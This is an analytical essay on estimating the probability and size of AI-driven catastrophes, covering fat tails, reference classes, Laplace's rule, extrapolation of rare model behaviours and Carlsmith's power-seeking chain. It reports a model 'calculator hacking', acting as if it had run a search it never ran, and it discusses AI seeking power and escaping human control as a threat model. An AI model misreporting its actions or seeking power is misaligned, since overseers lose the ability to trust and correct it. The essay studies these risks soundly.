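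All of these readings are well below 1, so the conclusion that the largest events dominate expected harm is more reliable than the figure of 0.23. But a power law fits any two points perfectly, so the two medians don't show whether the experts' curve is straight between them. The straight line also implies that more than half of AI catastrophes would kill everyone, but that result comes from extending the line to the maximum death toll, not from the medians themselves.

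### Cybercrime losses as a range

Some how-much questions are far easier because forecasters get regular feedback. For example, the FBI publishes the total losses from cybercrime reported to it every year. Losses were $10.3 billion in 2022. They reached $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the FBI (2025), and $20.877 billion in 2025, from just over a million complaints, as Morris reported in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*.

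LEAP asked experts what the total would be if AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid.

| Year | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid case, the Forecasting Research Institute also reported a one-in-four chance that losses would be $93 billion or more in 2031. Giving this figure along with the median is more useful than giving a single number because it shows how far off the forecaster expects to be. Such forecasts can also be checked, since across many of them about half of the outcomes should exceed the median and about a quarter should exceed the upper quartile.

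The forecasts look low next to the recent trend. Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, and another six years at that pace would bring them to about $86 billion in 2031. The median forecast implies growth of 22 per cent a year if AI progress is rapid and 14 per cent if it is slow. Three years is a short trend, and the experts may be right that growth will slow. Still, it is odd to expect cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they did in those three years if AI matches the best humans at nearly everything.

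The size of the tail matters much less here than it does for deaths. If the rapid forecast is lognormal (the logarithm of losses follows a bell curve), a median of $70 billion and an upper quartile of $93 billion imply an average of about $76 billion, only 9 per cent above the median. The annual total adds up a million complaints, most of them small relative to the total, which helps keep it predictable. An attack that shut down a payment system could be an exception, and the median and upper quartile don't show how much probability the experts gave to one. The total also covers only what victims report, so a campaign to encourage reporting could raise it without any increase in crime.

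### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the superforecasters, agreed that yes-or-no predictions are largely immune to extreme surprises, that real-world exposures mostly are not, and that people often confuse the two. Tetlock later thought the paper showed that forecasting tournaments and the study of extreme risks complement each other, while Taleb thought it showed the opposite.

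The dispute became public during the Covid pandemic, when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They wrote that past pandemics have a tail exponent below 1, and that the average of such a variable cannot be forecast because the theoretical average does not exist. Even at an exponent of about 1.13, where the average does exist, it takes 10^14 observations to estimate it as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. They recommended extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of the tail directly.

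Yet they also accepted that forecasters may be able to predict the chance of passing a threshold. Taleb gives the reason in an earlier working paper, *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*. A yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 1, so no single surprise can ruin a long record. The chance that 1,000 fair coin flips give at least 50 per cent more heads than expected is below one in 10^18. But a chance that small requires the outcomes to be independent. A hundred questions about AI may all depend on whether one technique keeps working, in which case a forecaster could get most of them wrong together.

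Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was never meant to estimate the size of extreme events. The American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose questions that experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 of these questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its competitors and an official control group.

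Their main argument is about false alarms. In an illustration based on rough estimates of skill, a superforecaster who wants to catch half of the real threats must accept false alarms in 16 per cent of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 31 per cent for an ordinary forecaster. Governments have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, and Taleb may be right that they should tolerate many when the stakes are extreme. But anyone who wants precautions against some possible disasters and not others, such as a new virus but not the Large Hadron Collider, is already judging probabilities.

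Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They said nobody knew how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

In the last round, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from events beyond K into two parts:

expected loss = K × P(X > K) + the area under P(X > x) for all x above K.

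A yes-or-no forecast gives only the first part, and when tails are fat the second can be far larger. They added that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in size. On the curve from LEAP's medians, for example, a 2 per cent event kills 830 million people and a 4 per cent event kills about 42 million, so a forecaster who is unsure whether the probability is 2 or 4 per cent is left with death tolls that differ by a factor of 20. With an exponent of 1.5, they would differ by a factor of only 1.6.

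Taleb and colleagues are right about the mathematics, which Tetlock and colleagues do not seriously contest. But Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" on the expected loss. By their own equation, the expected loss is at least K times the probability. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 really is 2 per cent, expected deaths are at least 16.6 million however fat the tail is, and that would be enough to justify a great deal of prevention.

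They also ask whether moving the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any decision. Often it would not, but Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had gone from 1 to 10 per cent. A better estimate matters when it moves the probability past the break-even point for some action, and there is no general rule for how often that happens. The 2023 reply also gives little guidance on how to tell serious warnings from frivolous ones. The 2020 paper limited its call for precaution to processes that multiply and threaten whole systems, but deciding whether AI is such a process also takes judgement.

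The weakness on Tetlock's side is that the minimum is only as reliable as the 2 per cent estimate. That estimate is outside the range of 10 to 90 per cent where superforecasters have shown their accuracy, and it covers the next 25 years rather than the next few months. Their record supports forecasts of small, near-term AI incidents much better than it supports this one.

### How far a set of thresholds can replace a how-much question

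The equation gives the expected loss as the area under a curve of probabilities, so as a compromise forecasters can answer yes-or-no questions at several thresholds and estimate the area from their answers. The median and upper quartile of the cybercrime range are already two points on such a curve, at 50 and 25 per cent.

Thresholds also force people to be clear about words like "war" or "disaster". To estimate the chance of a third world war, one forecaster from the group Samotsvety (2024) began with Metaculus forecasts of about 10 per cent each for a US–China war by 2035 and a Russia–NATO war. The forecaster then gave such wars a "maybe 50%" chance of killing more than 10 million people, which a probability of war alone would not show.

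LEAP's two thresholds for AI, 50 deaths and 830 million deaths, leave a very wide range of possibilities. For any death toll between them, the probability of reaching it could be anywhere from 2 to 62 per cent. For any toll above 830 million, up to the whole of humanity, it could be anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. Expected deaths from the largest AI-driven event by 2050 could therefore be as low as 17 million or as high as 664 million.

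More thresholds narrow this. The middle three rows below come from the straight line between LEAP's medians and are not anyone's forecasts.

| Deaths, at least | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 62% |
| 1 million | 9% |
| 10 million | 5.5% |
| 100 million | 3.2% |
| 830 million | 2% |

If a panel gave these answers, the range would shrink to between 18 and 180 million. Asking the panel would also test the power law, because a probability of 3 per cent for a million deaths implies a very different curve from a probability of 20 per cent.

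Over 90 per cent of the remaining uncertainty lies above 830 million deaths, so the best questions to add would ask for the probabilities that at least half of humanity dies and that everyone dies. If the answers were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the range would narrow again, to between 72 and 138 million. A scale whose last threshold is too low loses most of this information. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of the 24 AI risks a more than 5 per cent likelihood of catastrophic harm, but that category covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. On the straight line from LEAP's medians, the average event in that category would kill about 1.3 billion people.

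Taleb objects that copying an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. The number of deaths has an upper limit, so half a dozen well-chosen thresholds can approximate the loss reasonably well. The harder problem is getting the probabilities at those thresholds right. An error of one percentage point in the probability of at least 830 million deaths can change expected deaths by up to about 80 million. The same error at a threshold of 50 deaths changes them by at most 10,000 if the next threshold is a million. Forecasters can build a record on the low thresholds within a few years, but nearly all of the expected harm depends on the high ones.

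## Looking for comparable past cases

Forecasters with no record on a question can still count how often similar events have happened. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. These are base rates, and the people and years used to calculate each one are its reference class.

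The terrorism figure of 1 in 3.5 million is based on the years 1970 to 2007. Counting only 2001, when the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, gives a risk of roughly 1 in 95,000, while leaving that year out gives a risk far lower than 1 in 3.5 million. All three calculations are correct, but the answer depends on which years we treat as similar to next year.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem, usually seen as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency, also affects versions of the other main views, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who wants their beliefs to fit the evidence still has to decide which past cases are evidence. Naming the class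 ("1 in 3.5 million, judging by 1970 to 2007") removes the contradiction between the figures, but a person who has to act still needs to choose which figure to use.

Insurers can handle the problem of choosing a comparison class because they have so many cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an insurer that starts with all the drivers in a city and then narrows the class by age and type of car. Each step makes the drivers more alike but leaves fewer of them. If two formulas give different predictions for thousands of drivers, the insurer can wait a year and see which came closer to those drivers' claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

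### Laplace's rule and three reference classes

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, which is too confident when the record is short. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n trials without the event, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, the chance of n misses in a row. The average of p under those weights is

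∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2).

Here is what the rule gives for three classes that someone might use for AI. The 24 major technologies are an illustrative count.

| Reference class | Trials | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Years of AI research, none with an AI catastrophe | 70 | 1/72, or 1.4% a year |
| Years of human history, none with human extinction | 300,000 | 1/300,002, or 0.0003% a year |
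| Major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity | 24 | 1/26, or 3.8% for the next one |

The first annual figure is about 4,000 times the second. Changing the starting assumption makes much less difference. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.5/(n + 1), which halves the first figure to 0.7 per cent.

The chance of at least one event in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1). The AI research class therefore gives 12 per cent for the coming decade, close to Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent". This agreement is very weak support for Hubinger, because the rule gives high figures for anything new. The iPhone has been on sale for 19 years without causing a catastrophe, so the same rule gives a 4.8 per cent chance that it will cause one next year.

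The AI research class also counts all seventy years equally, although early programs could hardly have hurt anyone. Counting only the four years since the release of ChatGPT gives 17 per cent a year. Those years are more relevant, but the figure is higher only because there are fewer of them.

Almost all of human history passed without AI, so our survival so far is mostly evidence about disease, volcanoes and asteroids. The estimate also depends on the size of the disaster. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, so the record includes no extinction but does include a loss of that size. Laplace's full rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. With one such disaster in the past 1,000 years, that is 0.2 per cent a year, about 600 times the figure for extinction.

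An estimate based on past technologies depends on how they are counted. If none has yet caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one an 8.3 per cent chance of doing so when we count ten broad technologies, and 1 per cent when we count a hundred narrower ones. Some past technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could also still cause a catastrophe, so their outcomes aren't settled. And the estimate doesn't cover a set period, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2036 or 2050.

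### How many cases different AI risks have

Most AI risks have better reference classes than these. The table lists the risks by number of useful past cases, from most to fewest.

| Risk | Comparable cases | Main difference from the future |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | Crashes per mile, for human and machine drivers | New software and new cities |
| Fraud and cyber losses | About a million complaints a year to the FBI | New methods of attack, and changes in reporting |
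| Reported AI incidents | Press reports collected in public databases | Changes in press attention |
| Pandemics | At least five since 1900 | Natural outbreaks, without help from AI |
| Loss of control over a system more capable than people | None | The greater capability itself |

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate of car accident risk by about 20 per cent. The risk is a little harder to estimate for driverless cars, because a software update can change overnight how every car in a fleet drives. But crashes keep happening, so insurers can soon tell when an estimate is out of date.

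Incident counts look similar but are much less reliable. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to a million people could be counted as one incident or a million. Reports may double in a year because AI did twice as much harm or because journalists covered it twice as much. A forecaster can therefore predict the number of incidents in a database quite well and still know little about the harm.

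The world has had four influenza pandemics and Covid since 1900, a base rate of about 4 per cent a year. This rate is useful for forecasting natural pandemics. Tetlock and colleagues note that microbiology textbooks contained warnings of something like Covid 20 years earlier. For pandemics that someone starts with the help of an AI system, the base rate is only a starting point. Forecasters need other evidence to estimate how much the AI would add to the risk, because the five past cases don't show this.

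Nobody has yet lost control of a system more capable than people. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that artificial general intelligence is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it. The closest comparable cases are weaker systems that disobey instructions. These cases can show how often such behaviour occurs, but not whether people could stop a system better than them at planning and deception.

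### Whether extinction from AI has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a base rate is useful only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the one behind the event being forecast. In their view, the resemblance is closest for coin tosses, weaker for car accidents and weaker still for geopolitical events. They put extinction from AI far beyond all of these and call it "an event like no other". Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

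They also concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one obviously correct class. If similarity comes in degrees, poor classes should give a wide range of probabilities, but the argument doesn't show that a probability cannot exist. They conclude that a government imposing burdensome restrictions owes the public a justification, and that analogies this loose cannot provide one. A private forecaster could still have a probability under this view.

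Tetlock, whom they quote, is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster assessing a possible Greek exit could still look at three progressively narrower classes of events: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. The forecaster could then consider what was special about Greece.

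The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that produced the superforecasters, trained people to consider several reference classes before the details of a case, and to average their estimates when they had several. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's combined forecasts on more than 500 events were on the right side of 50 per cent about 86 per cent of the time.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for comparisons with past cases in forecasters' written rationales. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Laplace's rule can turn the second observation into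 a probability. With about six quarters without a launch and a forecast window of about one quarter, it gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Including the many launches of 2017 would give a higher probability.

Researchers trained a program on 200 written explanations, half of which used a comparison class, and then had it score explanations from several tournaments. The better forecasters used comparison classes more. This may be partly because careful people both look up base rates and do other things that help. But training and teamwork, which are known to improve accuracy, also led people to use comparison classes more.

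All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Tetlock's most unusual events are still far less unusual than extinction from AI, and they seem right. A Greek exit from the euro would have resembled other forced currency conversions because they also involve debts, banks and frightened savers. With AI, forecasters can assume the answer when they choose a reference class. A worried forecaster might choose species that met a more capable competitor, while a relaxed one might choose new tools. Much of their disagreement is about whether advanced AI will be more like a competitor or a tool.

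Having many cases would not necessarily help either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* extends the trend in a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years to estimate the probability of an attack that kills everyone. The estimate is 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, and titotal advises readers not to take it very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times smaller. A similar estimate for AI would be based on far fewer deaths, all caused by today's systems.

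Alexander accepts that the reference classes are poor and gives a probability anyway. On Astral Codex Ten, he argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50 per cent, and that people who find this absurd must know something. They know, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they should not treat it as a typical technology.

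The 50 per cent figure is the weakest part of this argument because it comes from dividing the future into "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not". Dividing it into destruction, great benefit and disappointment would give 33 per cent, so the reference class problem arises even under complete ignorance. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also criticises this figure. titotal illustrates where such reasoning leads with an imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 per cent chance of a huge eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

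The rest of Alexander's argument still holds, but it shows how little the count contributes to the final estimate. Suppose two people start from the 3.8 per cent base rate for a major new technology. One thinks the odds for AI are ten times as high and gets 29 per cent. The other thinks they are a tenth as high and gets 0.4 per cent. Both have used the base rate correctly, and almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from adjustments that no past case supports.

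Defenders of forecasting also reply that other grave risks lack a good set of comparable past cases. Only one war has involved nuclear attacks, yet governments still have to judge whether another might. Putting numbers on such risks is worthwhile because it makes people identify the events that would change their minds. But it could be just as useful if every number were ten times too high, so its usefulness doesn't show that the numbers are accurate.

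### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

A more sweeping objection comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the course of history. The argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only discover later, since predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it.
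3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

This seems to fit human extinction from AI well, since the outcome depends on inventions that do not exist yet, including the dangerous systems and any methods for controlling them.

Nobody can predict what a discovery will contain, but people can sometimes predict its effects. Moore's Law held up for decades, although nobody could have described the necessary inventions in advance. Similarly, someone can estimate the probability of extinction without describing future AI systems, by spreading belief over the possibilities. Popper's point is that anyone's list of possibilities will miss some of the important ones.

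The argument is therefore a reason to give a wide range, and a wider one for forecasts further ahead. It hardly affects a forecast of next year's fraud losses. Someone who cannot predict future knowledge cannot know whether researchers will make AI safe, so Popper's argument gives little support for calling the risk negligible.

Some of Popper's followers would rather not use probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, vmasrani proposes that people suggest possible actions and criticise them, repeat this more times for important decisions, then choose the action that best survives the criticism. This would probably improve many decisions, but a critic who says "that could never happen" is still judging a probability.

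### The survivor effect

The historical record has a different gap, because nobody survives to record a human extinction. If AI research carried a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction in each of 1,000 worlds, about 495 would still have people in them after seventy years. If the annual chance were 0.001 per cent, about 999 would. Survivors in both cases would have the same record of seventy years without an extinction.

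Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. If the survivors reason as though they could have been in any of the surviving worlds, they should favour the safer group by about two to one, because it has twice as many survivors. If they reason that they were bound to see a clean record in either group, they learn nothing from it about which group they are in.

The choice matters far more for the 300,000 years of human history. With an annual risk of 0.01 per cent, only about one world in ten trillion would last that long. The first way of reasoning therefore rules out such a risk almost completely, while the second leaves it open. People can still give a probability under either one. Under the second, they just can't use their own survival as evidence that the risk is low, so the top of their range is higher.

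Evidence from species that died out can partly replace the missing record. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.0001 per cent a year. That is not far from the 0.0003 per cent that Laplace's rule gave for humans, so the survivor effect probably hasn't hidden a very large natural risk. It could hide more of a man-made risk, since no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or AI. Tetlock and colleagues describe the sceptics' point that nobody will ever know how lucky people have been to avoid a third world war.

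The effect is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could record it. Seventy years without one are therefore evidence about events of that size, although for most of those years no AI system could have caused one.

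## Building a probability from a model or a chain of steps

Someone who knows how an event comes about can sometimes calculate its probability without a single past case. Nobody has ever seen an asteroid wider than 140 metres hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how often it happens. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, did so in three steps:

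1. By mid-2023 astronomers had found 10,502 asteroids of this size near the Earth. That was probably about 46 per cent of them, which implies a total of about 22,800.
2. The team calculated the paths of 5 million simulated asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.000091 impacts a year, or one about every 11,000 years.

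Because this estimate rests on only three hits, chance affects it considerably. Two hits would have given an impact every 17,000 years, and four would have given one every 8,000 years. A more detailed model, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), gives one every 20,000 years. The eight estimates that Nugent and colleagues list, from 1941 to 2025, differ by up to a factor of 50, although one from 1958 is almost the same as one from 2024.

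Small impacts provide a separate check. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that 748 recorded fireballs fit a power law over about a thousandfold range of energy. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, use an exponent of 2.7 for some of these records, which means that objects twice as wide arrive about one-sixth as often. If a 10-metre object arrives every ten years, as fireball observations suggest, extending this power law gives a 140-metre impact every 12,000 years and a one-kilometre impact every 2.5 million years. *NEOMOD 3*, which starts from telescope counts instead, gives 20,000 and 640,000 years, so the two methods agree to within a factor of about four.

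Even here, the model has an unexplained error. *NEOMOD 3* predicts that a 10-metre object will hit Earth only once every 40 years. Cheng and Scolnic compared four sets of observations with their own simulations and found that such impacts were 2 to 21 times as frequent as the simulations implied. Estimating the deaths from a large impact is harder still, because there is little data on global effects.

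Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because an impact is a purely physical event. With AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and no theory links these to a probability of extinction. Some researchers have tried to predict the computing power human-level AI would need from estimates of how many calculations the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the assumptions behind such predictions are far weaker than those in asteroid models, and that the result would not show whether people would lose control.

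### Extrapolating rare model behaviours

Their argument is strongest for extinction. Smaller failures leave more data, because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model and record how often it misbehaves. The nearest AI equivalent to counting fireballs comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used small tests to forecast the worst behaviour in much larger ones:

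1. For each test query, measure p, the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

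The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assumed the one called Gumbel.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a p of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries raises p to the power of two-thirds, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

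When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of tests, 72 per cent were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The result is useful, but the largest increase in the number of queries they tested was about a thousandfold, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase.

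The method also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn which tricks work and customers who find new uses for a model will break that assumption. A new model has its own values of p, so the developer has to measure them again.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested how much this matters between similar models. They took real conversations with an older model, had a newer one write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave. They compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

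For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as repeating the previous model's rates, although they did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency had changed most.

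Changes in what users asked caused less error than expected. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, and without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for using the method from one model update to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

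Other researchers make rare events more common so that they can estimate their probability from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighting each sample to reflect how likely the normal version is to produce it. This can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 to find one example.

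At still lower probabilities, the estimate depends heavily on the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used very small models to study outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate the probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 larger models and found that the estimates varied substantially with the model and the set of prompts. A developer who changes either one therefore needs a new estimate.

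### Carlsmith's six premises

These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, forecasters usually break the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The best-known example, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives the following probabilities for events by 2070.

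| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a realistic cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
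| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. The revised report keeps the original six figures, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think more likely. For example, raising both of the 40 per cent steps to 56 per cent would be enough to bring the result above 10 per cent.

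Small changes to every step make a large difference to the answer. Adding ten percentage points to each step, up to a maximum of 100, gives 12.7 per cent, about eight times the 1.6 per cent that comes from subtracting ten points from each. Few people could say whether their probability for the third premise is 30, 40 or 50 per cent, so an honest reader would give a range about that wide. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on mood and on which arguments came to mind.

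A chain does make disagreements easier to find. Someone who thinks AI already meets the first premise can replace the 65 per cent with 100 and get a total of 7.9 per cent. Two people whose totals are 1 and 40 per cent can compare their estimates for each step to find where they disagree.

### Whether chains make risks look too small

Critics think multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the final estimate too low, partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". If ten steps are each 99 per cent likely, all ten happen about 90 per cent of the time, but someone who cautiously gives each step 90 per cent gets about 35 per cent. People may also rate later steps too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. And a catastrophe could happen without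 one of the steps. For example, a scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

Carlsmith accepts that all of these can happen, but replies that a short argument has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many separate things must go wrong. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also gives about 5 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-step version and deliberately kept the numbers consistent. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for paths that skip a premise.

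### The spread behind an average

A single product also doesn't show how uneven the possibilities are. Suppose a chain has six steps, and the forecaster thinks each step's true probability is equally likely to be 30 or 90 per cent. Each step averages 60 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7 per cent. But most of the 64 equally likely combinations of low and high steps give a smaller risk.

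| Steps at 90% | Combinations out of 64 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 22 | 0.7% or less |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 18% |
| 6 | 1 | 53% |

The risk is 2 per cent or less in about two-thirds of the combinations, and the seven most dangerous combinations account for more than half of the average risk. The risk is very high only when nearly every step has a high value, because a low value at any one step reduces the whole product.

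A forecaster who has to give a single number should still give 4.7 per cent, not 2. The spread matters if there is time to investigate, because learning that one step has a probability of 30 per cent would cut the estimate to 2.3 per cent, while learning that it has a probability of 90 per cent would raise the estimate to 7 per cent.

The table also assumes that the steps are uncertain for unrelated reasons, which seems unlikely for AI. If controlling advanced AI is harder than people expect, several of Carlsmith's later steps all become more likely. In the extreme case, one unknown fact determines whether all six steps have a probability of 30 per cent or all six have a probability of 90 per cent. The average risk is then 27 per cent, even though each step still averages 60 per cent.

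A careful forecaster would reach 27 per cent by updating after each step. If the first step happens, it becomes more likely that every step has a 90 per cent chance, so the six conditional probabilities should be about 60, 75, 84, 88, 89 and 90 per cent. Someone who used 60 per cent each time would get 4.7 per cent. Failing to assume that the earlier steps have happened can therefore change the result more than adjusting every step by a few points.

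### Models of misuse and disasters nobody has seen

Deliberate misuse needs a different calculation, because many people may try and only one has to succeed. Suppose ten groups attempt a biological attack in a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. If AI increases the number of groups to 15 and doubles each group's chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26 per cent. A cyberattack model can use the same calculation, with more attempts and some data on how often they succeed.

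Researchers can test parts of such a model. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams playing malicious groups planned a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that the result leaves open whether the same teams would later find a deadlier weapon or other ways to use the model. The exercise is also evidence only about the chance of success with the AI of that time, not about how many groups will try.

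Carpenter and colleagues are more worried about disasters that nobody has thought of, since analysts can't give a probability to an event they haven't listed. They take their method from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying even the street corner and the wind. For AI, they propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios, that insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much it would cost, and that decision-makers combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly.

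The simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model multiplies the expected number of events by the average loss. If underwriters expect an AI disaster of some kind once every 50 years, with an average loss of $20 billion, it adds $400 million to the expected loss each year. This is a real improvement over counting only past disasters, which would put the
figure at zero, but the underwriters know much more about the cost of buildings in Atlanta than about how often an AI system might disable a power grid. A detailed story can also feel more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the scenario writers, which should help, and they accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

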